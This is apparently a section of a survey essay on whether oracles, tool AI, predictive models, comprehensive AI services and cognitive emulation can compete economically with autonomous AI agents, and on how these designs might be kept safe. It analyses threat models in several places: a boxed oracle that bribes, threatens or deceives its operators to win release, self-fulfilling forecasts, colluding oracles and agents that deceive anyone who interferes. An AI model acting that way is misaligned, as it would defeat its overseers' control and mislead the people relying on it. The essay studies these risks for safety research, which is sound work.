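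Common measures of progress also don't separate the benefit of letting a model act from the benefit of its advice. Agents may complete longer tasks than they did a year ago because the underlying models have improved, in which case the models' advice has probably improved too. Surveys of how many firms use agents, or profit from them, don't show what the same firms would have gained from advice. Counts of the code that programmers produce with AI are even harder to interpret, because more code does not always mean more useful software. A trial that gave two groups the same model, but let it act for one group and only advise the other, would measure the advantage directly.

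Developers' spending is indirect evidence of the economic advantage of agents. A manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of the company's training work now involves reinforcement learning. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that developers make AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The spending shows that developers expect agents to be profitable, but because reinforcement learning also improves reasoning, they may also hope to sell better advisers.

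Some observers doubt that this training can keep producing such large gains. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord analysed benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models and found that developers typically need 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much when the model answers. Developers could afford the increases so far because they started from a very low base, but Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon. Most further gains from this training would then require models to reason for longer, which raises the cost of each use.

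Higher running costs would make human supervision a smaller share of the total cost. If a task needs $20 of computation, $1 of human review adds only 5%. Christiano's expectation that supervision would become a growing burden may still be right for routine work, where a short answer is enough, but it is less likely to be right for the hardest problems.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) raises a different doubt. Developers were paying a supply chain of companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. The piece argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI was not imminent if they couldn't. Training of this kind could still produce valuable agents for the jobs it covers. Like Ord's argument, this one is a prediction about how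 far one method will go, not a measurement of slower progress.

### Tasks that need no autonomy

Some work is finished when the user receives the AI's answer, such as a forecast, a translation, a second opinion on a diagnosis or a list of hypotheses. In other cases people have to act on the answer, but their part takes very little of the total time. Gwern describes a tool that predicts which chemicals could become useful drugs, which doctors then test in trials. Letting the AI order a trial itself would not make the patients respond sooner.

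Amdahl's law gives a rough way to tell these cases apart. The next table uses it to show how much faster each of three invented tasks would be if nobody had to approve or carry out the AI's advice.

| Task | AI's time | Person's time | Other steps | Speed-up without the person | Speed-up if the AI were also ten times faster to begin with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding a customer | 1 minute | 9 minutes | None | 10 times | 91 times |
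| Fixing a software fault | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes of automatic tests | 1.33 times | 1.48 times |
| Testing a chemical | 1 hour | 8 hours | 1,000 hours in the laboratory | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |

For refunds, the advantage of removing the person grows as AI improves, as Gwern predicted, so an adviser would have little chance of competing on speed. In the laboratory, autonomy saves less than 1% of the time however fast the AI becomes, so a slightly better adviser would be worth more than an agent. Software falls between the two because the tests take the same time whether a person or an AI starts them.

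Besides saving time, an agent saves the person's wages and can take thousands of small steps that nobody would have the patience to approve. Its speed advantage could also grow if the task changed. If a one-hour simulation replaced the laboratory test, the person's eight hours would become the main delay, and an agent would finish in a fifth of the time an adviser would take.

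## Why were oracles set aside, and what did their defenders reply?

An oracle only answers questions, so it gives up more of an agent's economic advantage than any of the other designs. But the researchers who first studied oracles closely worried more about safety than about competition. The two objections need separate answers because making an oracle perfectly safe might not make it competitive with agents, and a dangerous oracle would still be dangerous even if every developer agreed to build only oracles.

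### Confining an oracle

Oracles appealed to researchers partly because the alternatives looked worse. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to grant their owners' wishes, and with sovereign AI, which acts on its own goals. It describes both as obviously dangerous. An oracle appears more benign, although its owners could use it destructively and some answers might themselves be dangerous.

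*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examines ways of confining an oracle. The oracle's operators would keep the computer physically isolated, give it no machinery to control, and let it answer only through a single narrow channel, such as text on a screen. They could also reset its memory between questions so that it could not carry out a plan over many conversations.

None of this stops an oracle from influencing people through its answers. An oracle that wanted more freedom might bribe or threaten its operators, pretend to be benevolent, or give advice whose side effects led to its release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had tested this by playing a boxed AI in text conversations, and some of the volunteers acting as guards agreed to let him out. The games showed that a human could sometimes persuade a guard, but he ran only a handful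 and kept the transcripts private, so they are weak evidence of how often persuasion would work. The 2012 paper therefore also considered how to shape what an oracle wants, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, thought a tool would avoid the problem because it would have no goals. He was criticising a plan to build a superintelligent agent with carefully designed goals. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for those goals, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way. People could inspect a tool's reasoning and use it to test a set of goals before giving them to an agent. He thought such a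 tool might help so much with designing a safe agent that all earlier work on safe design would become irrelevant.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that a tool would pose most of the same hazards. To recommend a plan, it has to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of different actions, search a space of plans far too large to examine in full, and explain the result. The explanation alone is a serious problem. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted.

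Requiring better explanations could make the problem worse. If designers reward a tool for outcomes the user would like, it may say something false that leads the user to those outcomes. If they reward it for leaving the user with accurate beliefs, it may choose statements that become true because the user believes them. A reader of *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* raised the related problem that a tool could predict either what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the tool recommends it, and these can differ.

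Yudkowsky argued that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He did not claim that tools were as dangerous as agents, and he allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best solution. Karnofsky's case depended on programmers being able to separate the step that scores actions from the step that carries them out, which is easy in a route planner. In a large neural network, programmers don't write the scoring step, so they can't be sure that it contains no goals.

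### Someone will build an agent anyway

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, objected that even if a tool were perfectly safe, somebody would soon build an agent. He argued that an AI that acted without people in the loop would be far more effective at whatever its builders wanted, and also far more dangerous. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) expected autonomous systems to become increasingly dominant wherever the stakes were high, opponents were trying to win and speed mattered.

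Military drones fit that description. A commenter under a later defence of oracles listed reasons for armed forces to make drones autonomous. Remotely piloted drones need a lot of bandwidth, and an enemy can jam the signal. Air combat is already close to the limits of human reactions, and operators are expensive to train and make mistakes when they are bored. An army that keeps people in the loop may lose to one that doesn't, and that risk is a much stronger incentive to automate than a higher wage bill.

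Karnofsky had already answered a version of this objection. He argued that a programmer who ignored ordinary caution and released an agent to get ahead of competitors would be just as likely to ignore the Singularity Institute's theory of safe goals, since applying it would also slow the project down. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good reply to the Institute, whose own plan required patience, but it is less effective against Christiano, who wanted a safety method with so little overhead that even a developer in a hurry would use it.

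Readers also disagreed about whether agents were inevitable. One compared them to the atomic bomb and thought somebody would build them once people knew they were possible. Another pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout. That reader conceded that such weapons need huge facilities and political will, while an agent might need only fast computers and the knowledge of how to make one.

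The later defence was *In defense of Oracle AI research* (2019) by Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He accepted that nobody knew how to build a safe oracle but thought the argument from competition was backwards. In his view, however capable a safe system is, someone will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one, so society will have to coordinate eventually. It might as well do so once it has oracles, which could help people invent technology and make better decisions.

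Byrnes also thought a rule limiting AI to oracles would be easier to enforce. Auditors might be able to check that an advanced AI only displays output on a screen, but they would struggle to judge whether an agent's effects on the world were small enough. A rogue employee could remove an agent's permission checks, but turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work. He admitted that the extra work might not be much of a barrier.

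Commenters doubted that the line would be clear in practice. Soldiers who trust a robot that points out snipers may end up shooting wherever it points, and officials may follow an AI's advice to avoid blame. In both cases, a person would be making the decision only formally. A company that profits from automation would insist that each upgrade fell on the permitted side of the line. In 2022, Byrnes added a note to his post saying that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. His idea of a technical barrier has held up worst because, as one of Barak's readers pointed out, people can easily turn a language model into an agent.

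### Which objection did more to end interest?

Nobody has surveyed researchers about why they set oracles aside, so the main evidence is the order of events. The safety objections came from the people most likely to have worked on oracles. By the end of 2012, they had concluded that a safe oracle would be hard to build, which removed the idea's main attraction. In 2016, when few researchers were defending oracles, Gwern published his argument that agents would outperform tools.

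Competition probably did more than the safety problems to prevent a revival of oracle research. Researchers later found partial solutions to manipulation, as the next sections describe, but a safe oracle still seemed unlikely to displace agents. Researchers might have worked more on the safety problems if solving them had seemed likely to protect the world from other people's agents.

Supporters of the competitiveness premise still worked on question answering. As Byrnes pointed out, Christiano co-wrote *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposes training AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. This is a way to get trustworthy answers from an AI, which is also what an oracle's designers would want. Christiano's interest in it suggests that he objected more to permanently banning AI from acting than to studying how it answers questions.

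### A few decisive answers

An oracle does not have to succeed commercially if a few of its answers are valuable enough. Byrnes suggested asking an oracle how to build a better oracle or a safe agent, and Karnofsky had proposed much the same use for a tool AI. A developer could do this privately, without selling any answers.

Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its competitors. It spends two months building an oracle, three months questioning it, and four months checking the answers and using them to build a safe agent. It finishes with three months to spare. If checking and building take eight months instead, it finishes a month too late. An oracle that answered twice as fast would save only six weeks, so the plan depends mostly on how quickly people can verify and use the answers.

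The best questions therefore have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A computer can check each step of a mathematical proof, but a design for a safe agent is usually harder to check because a subtle flaw might appear only once the agent is running. Decisive answers would also give a manipulative oracle its best opportunity, because people would do the most with them. If the answer is a design for an agent, the oracle has helped make agents safe but has not replaced them.

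### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke published a design in 2017 that would remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers, for example through self-fulfilling predictions.

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month, but if a trusted oracle announces a 99% chance, customers will withdraw their money and the chance will rise to 99%. The operators score the oracle by squaring the difference between its forecast and the result, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. When a forecast p matches the true probability, the average score is p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for a forecast of 2% and 0.0099 for a forecast of 99%. The oracle would therefore score better on average by announcing 99% and causing the bank to fail, and either forecast would look accurate afterwards.

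The counterfactual oracle avoids this by scoring answers only when nobody reads them:

1. The operators ask a question whose answer they will be able to check later.
2. The oracle produces an answer, which a computer records without showing it to anyone.
3. A random process decides, say once in every 100 questions, to hide the answer permanently.
4. If it hides the answer, the operators wait to see what happens, and the computer scores the answer for accuracy.
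5. If it doesn't, people read the answer and use it, and the oracle gets a fixed reward whatever it said.

The oracle has to answer without information about whether anyone will read its answer. Its expected reward is 0.01 times the reward for accuracy when nobody reads the answer, plus 0.99 times a constant that is the same for every answer. The oracle can therefore improve its expected reward only by being accurate in the case where nobody reads the answer. A forecast of 99% can't cause a bank run in that case, so the best answer is 2%.

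The oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody received it. That is useful for a flood warning, because people want to know what will happen if they do nothing. It is less useful for judging a plan that people would carry out only on the oracle's advice, because they wouldn't carry it out if the answer were hidden. Learning is also slow. If one answer in 100 is hidden, developers have to ask about 100 questions for each one they can score, and a five-year forecast takes five years to check.

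Using several oracles can bring the original problem back. Suppose two oracles make forecasts about the same bank, and each forecast is randomly hidden or shown, independently of the other. When one forecast is hidden, people will usually still read the other. If the second oracle forecasts a 99% chance that the bank will fail, it probably will, so the first oracle does best by forecasting 99% too. The second oracle has the same incentive to match the first. Hiding all the related forecasts together prevents this.

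Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed an oracle that chooses from a short list written by people, for questions that a hidden answer can't settle. A choice among ten options conveys at most about 3.3 bits, too little for a persuasive message. If all the options are safe, the operators can therefore read every answer and reward the oracle for how well its choice works out.

Both designs depend on the physical confinement holding and on training producing a system whose only goal is its reward in the current episode. An oracle with a different goal could still use a visible answer to pursue it.

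A counterfactual oracle could produce research as well as forecasts. Its operators could ask what a team of scientists will write after a year's work on a problem. In one case out of 100, the team would do the work, and the operators would score the prediction against the result. In the other 99, the team would read the predicted paper immediately. Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes in 2019 for good questions to put to his oracles, which suggests that useful questions were hard to find.

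### Conditioning a language model

Language models let researchers try something similar with systems developers were already building. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues treated a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in a given situation. Conditioning the model means describing that situation in the prompt. A user who wants help with AI safety might supply the title page of a paper by careful human researchers and let the model predict the rest.

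If the text the model is continuing seems too good for a person to have written, the most likely author may be a future AI, possibly one whose goal is to mislead its readers. The danger is that the model could then reproduce what that AI would write, even if the model itself had no goals.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an AI wrote the requested paper depends on how hard a problem the paper must solve. Suppose people write 99.9% of the relevant papers and AI systems write the rest. If a person's paper has a one in 100 chance of solving a moderately hard problem and an AI's has a one in two chance, AI systems write about 5% of the papers that solve it. If the chances for a very hard problem are one in a million for a person and one in 100 for an AI, AI systems write about 91% of the papers that solve it. These figures are invented, but they show why asking for better work can make the answer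 less trustworthy.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested prompts that make a human author more likely, for example by describing a world in which advanced AI has been delayed. They also considered how a model's published predictions might affect the text it is predicting, which is the problem the counterfactual oracle addresses. They expected careful conditioning to work for human-level and slightly superhuman abilities, and called it the safest known way to get them from language models, but they did not expect it to remain safe for much greater abilities.

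They also analyzed competitiveness, separating how hard a predictor is to build from how useful it would be. Building one took little extra work in 2023, because companies already trained their models mainly to predict text. Its usefulness was more doubtful, since a model that predicts only human authors can't do work far beyond what people can. It could still do human-level work much faster than people, and developers could use it to speed up safety research before more powerful systems arrived. Like the plan for a few decisive answers, this requires the predictor to be useful early enough, but not to outsell agents.

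### After predictors became agents

Developers soon trained their language models to do more than predict. Conditioning still makes sense for a model that has only been pretrained, but after reinforcement learning nobody can assume that a model still only predicts what a person would write. Hubinger and colleagues had recognised that training with human feedback might give a model goals, or might only change which text it predicts, in which case their analysis would still apply. Developers have used much more reinforcement learning since 2024, which makes it harder to rely on leading models still being only predictors.

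Sotala was right about the incentive to build agents, but the first widely useful general AI systems were more like Karnofsky's tools than agents. They answered questions on many subjects without obvious long-term goals, and companies sold them as chatbots before selling agents. This counts against the older expectation that general intelligence had to start with an agent's goals. But it doesn't help the case for oracles in a competitive world, because the same companies turned the same kind of model into agents within a few years.

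Research on safe prediction has continued on a smaller scale. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules*, released in December 2024, deals with a person who asks what would happen under each of several options and then picks one. Only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked, so a predictor has an incentive to steer the person towards whichever option is easiest to forecast. Hudson uses two predictors and rewards each for being more accurate than the other. An easier option helps both equally, so neither gains by steering the choice. In a simple simulated environment, this training improved the forecasts and the resulting decisions, and could remove manipulative behaviour the predictors had already learned.

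Unlike the counterfactual oracle, Hudson's predictors can advise on plans that people carry out only because of the advice. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety argument centres on a predictor that belongs to the same line of research.

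## Did comprehensive AI services need to compete with agents?

Defenders of oracles mostly agreed that an oracle would do less than an agent, but argued that people could accept the loss. Eric Drexler denied that his own design, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), involved a loss. CAIS permits agents but has no single agent that does everything, and Drexler thought customers would hardly miss having one.

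### How services add up to general intelligence

Drexler starts from the way people make AI systems. Research and development consists of many separate tasks, such as designing a network, adjusting the settings for its training and testing the result. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these as well. The model then builds up in four steps:

1. Researchers build AI services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources.
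2. Some of these services automate parts of AI research. By 2018, programs were already finding network designs that outperformed those of human experts.
3. Faster research produces better algorithms and training methods, which go into the next generation of services, including the ones that do research.
4. Eventually the services can interpret a customer's request, suggest a way to meet it, build and test the new system, and monitor it in use.

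By the fourth step, the collection can supply a service for almost any task someone describes. Drexler counts this as general intelligence, although no single member can do everything. AI also improves itself in a sense, because better AI helps produce better AI, but no system rewrites its own code. Earlier writers on AI risk had usually pictured one agent making itself more and more intelligent.

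A service can know a great deal and still have a narrow job. An excellent translation system would need to understand chemistry to translate a chemistry book, and human motives to translate a novel, but it would still only turn one text into another and then stop. Drexler expects training to keep the system's job narrow, because any computation used for other aims would make it slower or worse at translating. This is plausible for aims that take a lot of computation, but training would put little pressure on the system to drop a habit that takes almost none.

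### Designing a bridge

Drexler describes how a set of services could handle engineering design. The next table applies his scheme to an invented example of a town that wants a bridge.

| Service | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The town's wishes in ordinary language | A clearer list: buses must be able to cross, and the trees on the bank must stay |
| Specification | The clearer list | The span, loads, budget and legal limits in technical terms |
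| Design | The specification | Hundreds of candidate designs, each simulated and scored |
| Review | The best candidates | The flaws in each, with the weak designs removed |
| Construction planning | The design the council has chosen | Orders, a timetable and dates for inspections |

Suppose the review shows that no existing service can predict how the current will wear away the riverbed around the piers. A development service would gather data from other rivers, train a predictor and test it on old bridges with known histories. The town would gain this ability without anyone building a system that can do everything.

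The council has to choose a design, which takes time. Drexler doesn't attribute this delay to safety, since the purpose of design is to give people what they want, and somebody has to find out what that is. He makes a similar point about medical research, where the law already requires human oversight of clinical trials. An AI agent that invented a drug would have to wait for the same approvals as a set of AI services that invented one.

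### "No compelling value"

Drexler's report has a section titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He uses "AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent" to mean a single system that has every ability, modifies itself and tends to pursue its own goals in the world. He argues that customers want results such as a spacecraft design or a mathematical proof, which services can supply, and that existing services can develop any that are missing. He therefore calls the incentives to build risky, self-transforming agents "remarkably small".

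He also argues that a unified agent would be no simpler than the services it replaced. It would still have to interpret requests, propose designs and test them, and "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away". Keeping the functions separate also lets engineers test each component, compare rival versions and use one service to look for faults in another's work.

Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over decisions that depend on speed, such as launching defensive missiles or trading on financial markets. Strategic decisions are less urgent, so he expects leaders to keep control of them: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." When someone at his 2018 talk asked whether a system with general learning and universal competence would be more competitive, he replied that "agents are great" and that the question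 was "what kind and for what scope".

This answer deals with the objection to systems that cannot act, but CAIS still faces competition from a general agent that does the same work inside one system. Drexler's black-box argument shows that services could perform all the same functions as such an agent, though the two approaches can differ greatly in speed, price and quality.

### One system or many?

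Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report, doubted that separate services would continue to perform as well as integrated systems. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had once divided a problem into stages and designed each stage by hand, but they got better results by training one network to do the whole task, a method known as end-to-end training. Shah expected the same to happen with services. For a given task, he thought a structured system would usually come first because it needs less data and computation. With enough of both, an integrated system would outperform it, while people moved on to harder tasks that only structured systems could yet manage.

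Drexler replied to Shah that a broad set of abilities is not a single task to train for. Organic chemistry and ancient Greek have little to do with each other, so he saw small gains from connecting them directly. Where a connection helps, engineers can train two services together or let them exchange information in a form that people cannot read. Shah thought this would undo much of the safety benefit, because tighter integration makes it harder to tell what each service knows and to notice when one behaves maliciously.

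Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, described a dilemma in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). The more powerful a service is, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe on its own, but developers will struggle to combine weaker services into something that can compete with a unified agent. His example of a task that is hard to divide among services was writing the critique itself. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service would pass such an impression to another.

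Services could be at a disadvantage because information can be lost at each handover, and a unified agent has no handovers. To use invented figures, if a job passes through ten services and each passes on 95% of what the next one needs, only about 60% reaches the end (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). But handovers are also places to check the work, and a unified agent has fewer natural points for catching mistakes. If checks recover four-fifths of what each service would have lost, 99% survives each step and about 90% reaches the end.

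Ngo also thought that many services would need the same mental faculties, so combining the services in one system would be more efficient. If that system could learn a new job as quickly as a person does, nobody would need to train a new service for that job.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander found Drexler's picture persuasive in many ways. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, whereas engineers made the car, the crane and the gun separately. But he wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, for example by learning in simulated worlds, and, much like Gwern, whether agents would think better. He also thought that if services achieved less than a general agent, people would eventually feel pressure to build the agent. He knew Drexler disagreed but didn't understand why. The likely reason is that Drexler did not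 think services would achieve less.

### Owners with open-ended goals

Some customers may not want a bounded service. One reader argued in 2023 that CAIS meets all the needs of the productive economy but not those of an individual who simply wants more money. That person would value an agent that keeps looking for opportunities and acting on them with almost no supervision.

A set of services could propose ten investments every morning for the owner to approve. This would be a poor substitute for an agent if the owner is paying to avoid the work, or makes money from thousands of small transactions. In his 2018 talk, Drexler mentioned a money-maximising system with free access to the internet as a source of "nasty scenarios". Such a system is dangerous partly because somebody would want it.

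The same demand could arise inside a company. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI proposes or on how another carries it out. Shareholders would have little reason to keep paying the executive, and might connect the systems and tell them to maximise share value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The scenario also weakens Drexler's expectation that leaders will keep strategic control. Presidents and chief executives may well refuse to give up power, but shareholders who would gain from the change can dismiss a chief executive.

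Even if services came first, Ngo expected unified agents to overtake them, and he didn't want to rely on global coordination to prevent that. He concluded, less confidently than he made his other claims, that technical researchers should concentrate on agents with unbounded goals unless CAIS were much easier to make safer. Reducing a 50% risk by 10% removes five percentage points, while reducing a 5% risk by 90% removes only 4.5. This argument directs research away from CAIS because CAIS is expected to be both safer and less competitive than agents. Ngo still thought it worth investigating how AI systems made of bounded parts might be safer or more dangerous, and he valued CAIS more as a research agenda than as a prediction.

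### Could someone assemble an agent from services?

Drexler wrote in 2019 that AI services would lower the barriers to building dangerous agents, and that AGI would probably "be realized unless actively prevented" because so many people dream of it. In 2023 he repeated that, in his model, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably.

Drexler relied on services to contain hostile agents. If advanced services came first, people could use them to detect such agents, plan a defence and build up a large advantage in resources. The AI safety researcher Wei Dai asked when people would have time for these preparations. In his view, someone could connect a planning service to a service that carries out plans, give both internet access, and have a general agent almost as soon as the services existed.

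Shah answered on Drexler's behalf that this would not be an AGI agent in Drexler's sense, because the plan maker and the plan executor would both have bounded tasks. The plan maker might think for an hour and then stop, and the executor might take only the next step. Dai replied that a plan to cure cancer could still include deceiving anyone who might interfere with it. Shah accepted this but thought the danger would be easier to deal with in a written plan that people or other services could inspect. He found it hard to explain why.

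Their exchange anticipated how companies would later build agents. In a typical agent, software calls a language model in a loop to choose each step. Each call is a bounded service, and an inspector can read the commands that pass between the model and its tools. But a developer can add the loop very quickly, which leaves little time for the preparation that Drexler's defence requires. Without modifying itself, such an agent may also do most of the work that customers would want from Drexler's AGI agent.

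### What language models changed

When Drexler reviewed his report in July 2023, he thought its general picture still fitted well but acknowledged that he had not foreseen anything like large language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general model could translate, summarise and write code, and developers could adapt it to a particular job with instructions or a little extra training.

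Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, had made a similar criticism a month earlier. He had the impression from CAIS that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. General models made that unnecessary, because most of the expensive training happens once and serves every task.

Drexler conceded that language models made general agents easier to achieve than he had thought. The models also weakened his argument that a unified agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, though in his view not decisively. He kept his central claim, writing that he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents would be more valuable. He thought people would probably build them anyway.

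This concession makes his claim harder to defend. If unified systems are cheap to build, they can win customers without being much more valuable than separate systems. In 2019, advocates of a unified agent had to justify an expensive breakthrough. Now a firm that already pays for a general model needs a reason to divide its work among separate systems.

### The forecast and the products of 2025–2026

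Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, warns against treating it as a forecast. In *How and why to read Drexler on AI* (2026), he argues that Drexler wants readers to see what they could build, not simply to predict how people will build AI or prescribe how they should. This is a fair description of much of Drexler's writing, but in the 2019 report Drexler asked readers to give CAIS "substantial and arguably predominant weight" when thinking about how superintelligent AI might emerge. A model given that much weight should be checked against events.

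| What Drexler expected | Products in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives as services before it arrives as general agents | Correct. Companies sold chatbots and access to models before they sold capable agents |
| Different systems specialise in different services | Mostly wrong for language and programming, but right for fields such as protein structure and weather forecasting |
| AI speeds up AI research without needing general agents | Right at first, but developers now use general coding agents for much of this work |
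| People have little practical reason to build self-modifying agents with open-ended goals | Hardly tested, since most commercial agents work on assigned tasks and do not retrain themselves |

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, praises Drexler for foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services. That success for CAIS concerns only what arrived first, so Shah could still have been right about what would happen next.

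Bounded services remain common for routine, high-volume tasks. For example, software sends a recording to a transcription service or a payment to a fraud detector, gets an answer and continues. A general agent could do these jobs, but it would be slower and more expensive. Specialised scientific models also remain in use, and agents can call them as tools. A coding agent that needs a weather forecast would do better to call a weather model than to reason about the weather in words.

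Agents have replaced services mainly where each step depends on the result of the last one. Early AI programming tools suggested the next few lines of code, and a person decided what to do with them. Coding agents read the program, edit several files, run tests and correct their mistakes, sometimes working for hours. AI research assistants likewise search the web, decide what to read next and write up the results. Many customer-service chatbots once had separate components to classify a request, extract the details and choose a reply, and a single language model can now do all three. These cases resemble Shah's forecast more than Drexler's.

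Whether a coding agent is evidence against CAIS depends on how "service" is defined. The customer assigns a task, pays for a limited amount of computation and receives a program, which fits Drexler's definition. Ngo complained in 2019 that the idea of a service was too fuzzy to apply to much more powerful AI. If a service is any system that does something for a customer within a limit, no successful agent could refute the forecast. If services are only separate systems with known jobs and visible connections, the forecast could fail, and in software development it largely has. Most of the safety benefits come from this narrower version of CAIS, because they depend on people being able to see and test the parts.

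### Open agencies

Drexler revised the design in 2023, after language models had made it easy to give one model many roles. He called the result the open agency model. It resembles a well-run organisation more than a market of services:

1. Several models, trained or instructed differently, propose plans.
2. Other models criticise the plans and estimate their costs and risks.
3. People choose a plan.
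4. Task-focused agents carry out its parts, each with a limited job and budget.
5. Monitors report the results, and people revise the plan.

To stop models from colluding, Drexler would give them different knowledge and roles, make critics compete to find flaws, and leave them no memory of earlier interactions. All the models could be versions of the same general model, so this design doesn't need the specialised systems he expected in 2019. But they may then share the same weaknesses, and five critics could all miss the same flaw.

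An open agency pays for extra models, but this matters less when the plan itself is expensive to carry out. Suppose a plan costs $1 to draft and $200 to carry out. A single agent spends $201. An open agency that pays for five drafts at $1 each and ten criticisms at 20 cents each spends $207, or 3% more, not counting the time of the person who chooses the plan. If carrying out the plan costs only $1, the agency spends $8 and the agent $2. Open agencies therefore look most competitive for large projects, where a bad plan would also do the most harm.

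Delay could be a bigger problem than money. A commenter on Drexler's 2023 review argued that people will build unified agents because they are economically and militarily attractive, and that an open agency would react too slowly to stop a hostile one. The commenter wanted trustworthy unified agents as guardians instead. Another reader answered that armed forces prefer equipment they can test, and that a self-modifying system would fail its acceptance trials because it would not remain the system they had tested. But a military agent doesn't have to modify itself to be fast. Drexler would let AI systems make quick decisions under a strategy that people had approved in advance, so the disagreement is mainly about how often events would fall outside that strategy.

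In his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, Drexler has continued to argue for specialisation. The summary of a June 2025 article describes an AI ecosystem in which "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". A general model would understand the request and pass parts of the work to other systems. Many agents already work this way, handing searches or tests to tools or to other copies of the model. But in these agents the general model usually decides how to divide the work, whereas an open agency reserves the important choices for people.

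In May 2025 Drexler also published articles about the competition itself, arguing against betting the future on winning an AI arms race and discussing the use of strategic pressure to bring about cooperation that benefits both sides. Cotton-Barratt describes the approach as a kind of judo, in which people change the situation so that powerful actors serve everyone's interests by pursuing their own. Governments might then accept an open agency's slower decisions in return for assurance about what their rivals' AI systems were doing.

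## How did cognitive emulation propose to survive being slower?

Drexler thought that AI services could supply nearly everything customers wanted from a general agent. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, who founded Conjecture in March 2022, did not claim this for cognitive emulation (CoEm). Their February 2023 proposal presents CoEm as a slower but much safer path to general AI. The proposal does not explain how a slower design could make a difference while other companies were building more powerful systems as fast as they could.

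### Copying the logic of thought

Conjecture wanted to reproduce the logic of human thinking without simulating the neurons behind it. A CoEm would go through the steps a person takes to solve a problem. Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out a step, as long as it did nothing the designers had not accounted for. Conjecture compares this to Rust, a programming language that rules out certain memory errors except in sections the programmer has marked "unsafe". The designers would likewise mark every part whose workings they did not understand.

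The proposal uses "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing why. Modern language models consist largely of Magic, and they gain abilities when developers add more of it. A CoEm would contain as little Magic as possible.

A CoEm for chess might list the opponent's threats, pick out a few promising moves and look several turns ahead, leaving a record that a person could follow. One reader, a club-level player, doubted that people play this way, because the player's own good moves came mostly from an intuition that nobody could put into words. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, seemed to work in much the same way, combining an opaque network with a search through possible moves. Conjecture accepts that a lot of human intuition is Magic too. A system could therefore meet the requirement to reason as people do without reasoning in steps they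 understand.

Conjecture hoped that designers who understood each step could predict the system's abilities and keep them within the human range. Laws and institutions already work for beings of roughly human ability, so they should also work for a CoEm. As a test, Conjecture suggests that replacing a person in an organisation with a CoEm should not greatly change how the organisation behaves. A careless or malicious user could still do great harm with one.

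Conjecture intended CoEms as a temporary measure. People would use them to speed up research on aligning much more powerful systems, and the company hoped to end the period of greatest danger before anyone deployed artificial general intelligence.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) also rules out autonomous agents. A person would stay in the loop, and the system would build a module for each human-level task. A CoEm would therefore be held back by the need for human supervision as well as by the cap on its abilities. Conjecture acknowledged that such systems would be less powerful than superintelligence and wrote that "this is the point".

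### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

A footnote to the proposal illustrates the slower path with two chess programs. Deep Blue took a lot of specialised human work, while AlphaZero was in some sense simpler and far stronger. CoEm resembles Deep Blue only in the labour it needs, since Deep Blue won largely by examining some 200 million positions a second, which is not how people play.

The concession in the footnote covers both weaker performance and a delay. The chess programs illustrate only the weaker performance, because Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 20 years before AlphaZero appeared. Shah expected structured AI systems to have a similar head start over integrated ones, but CoEm had none, because large language models were already on sale in 2023 and Conjecture had yet to build the structured alternative.

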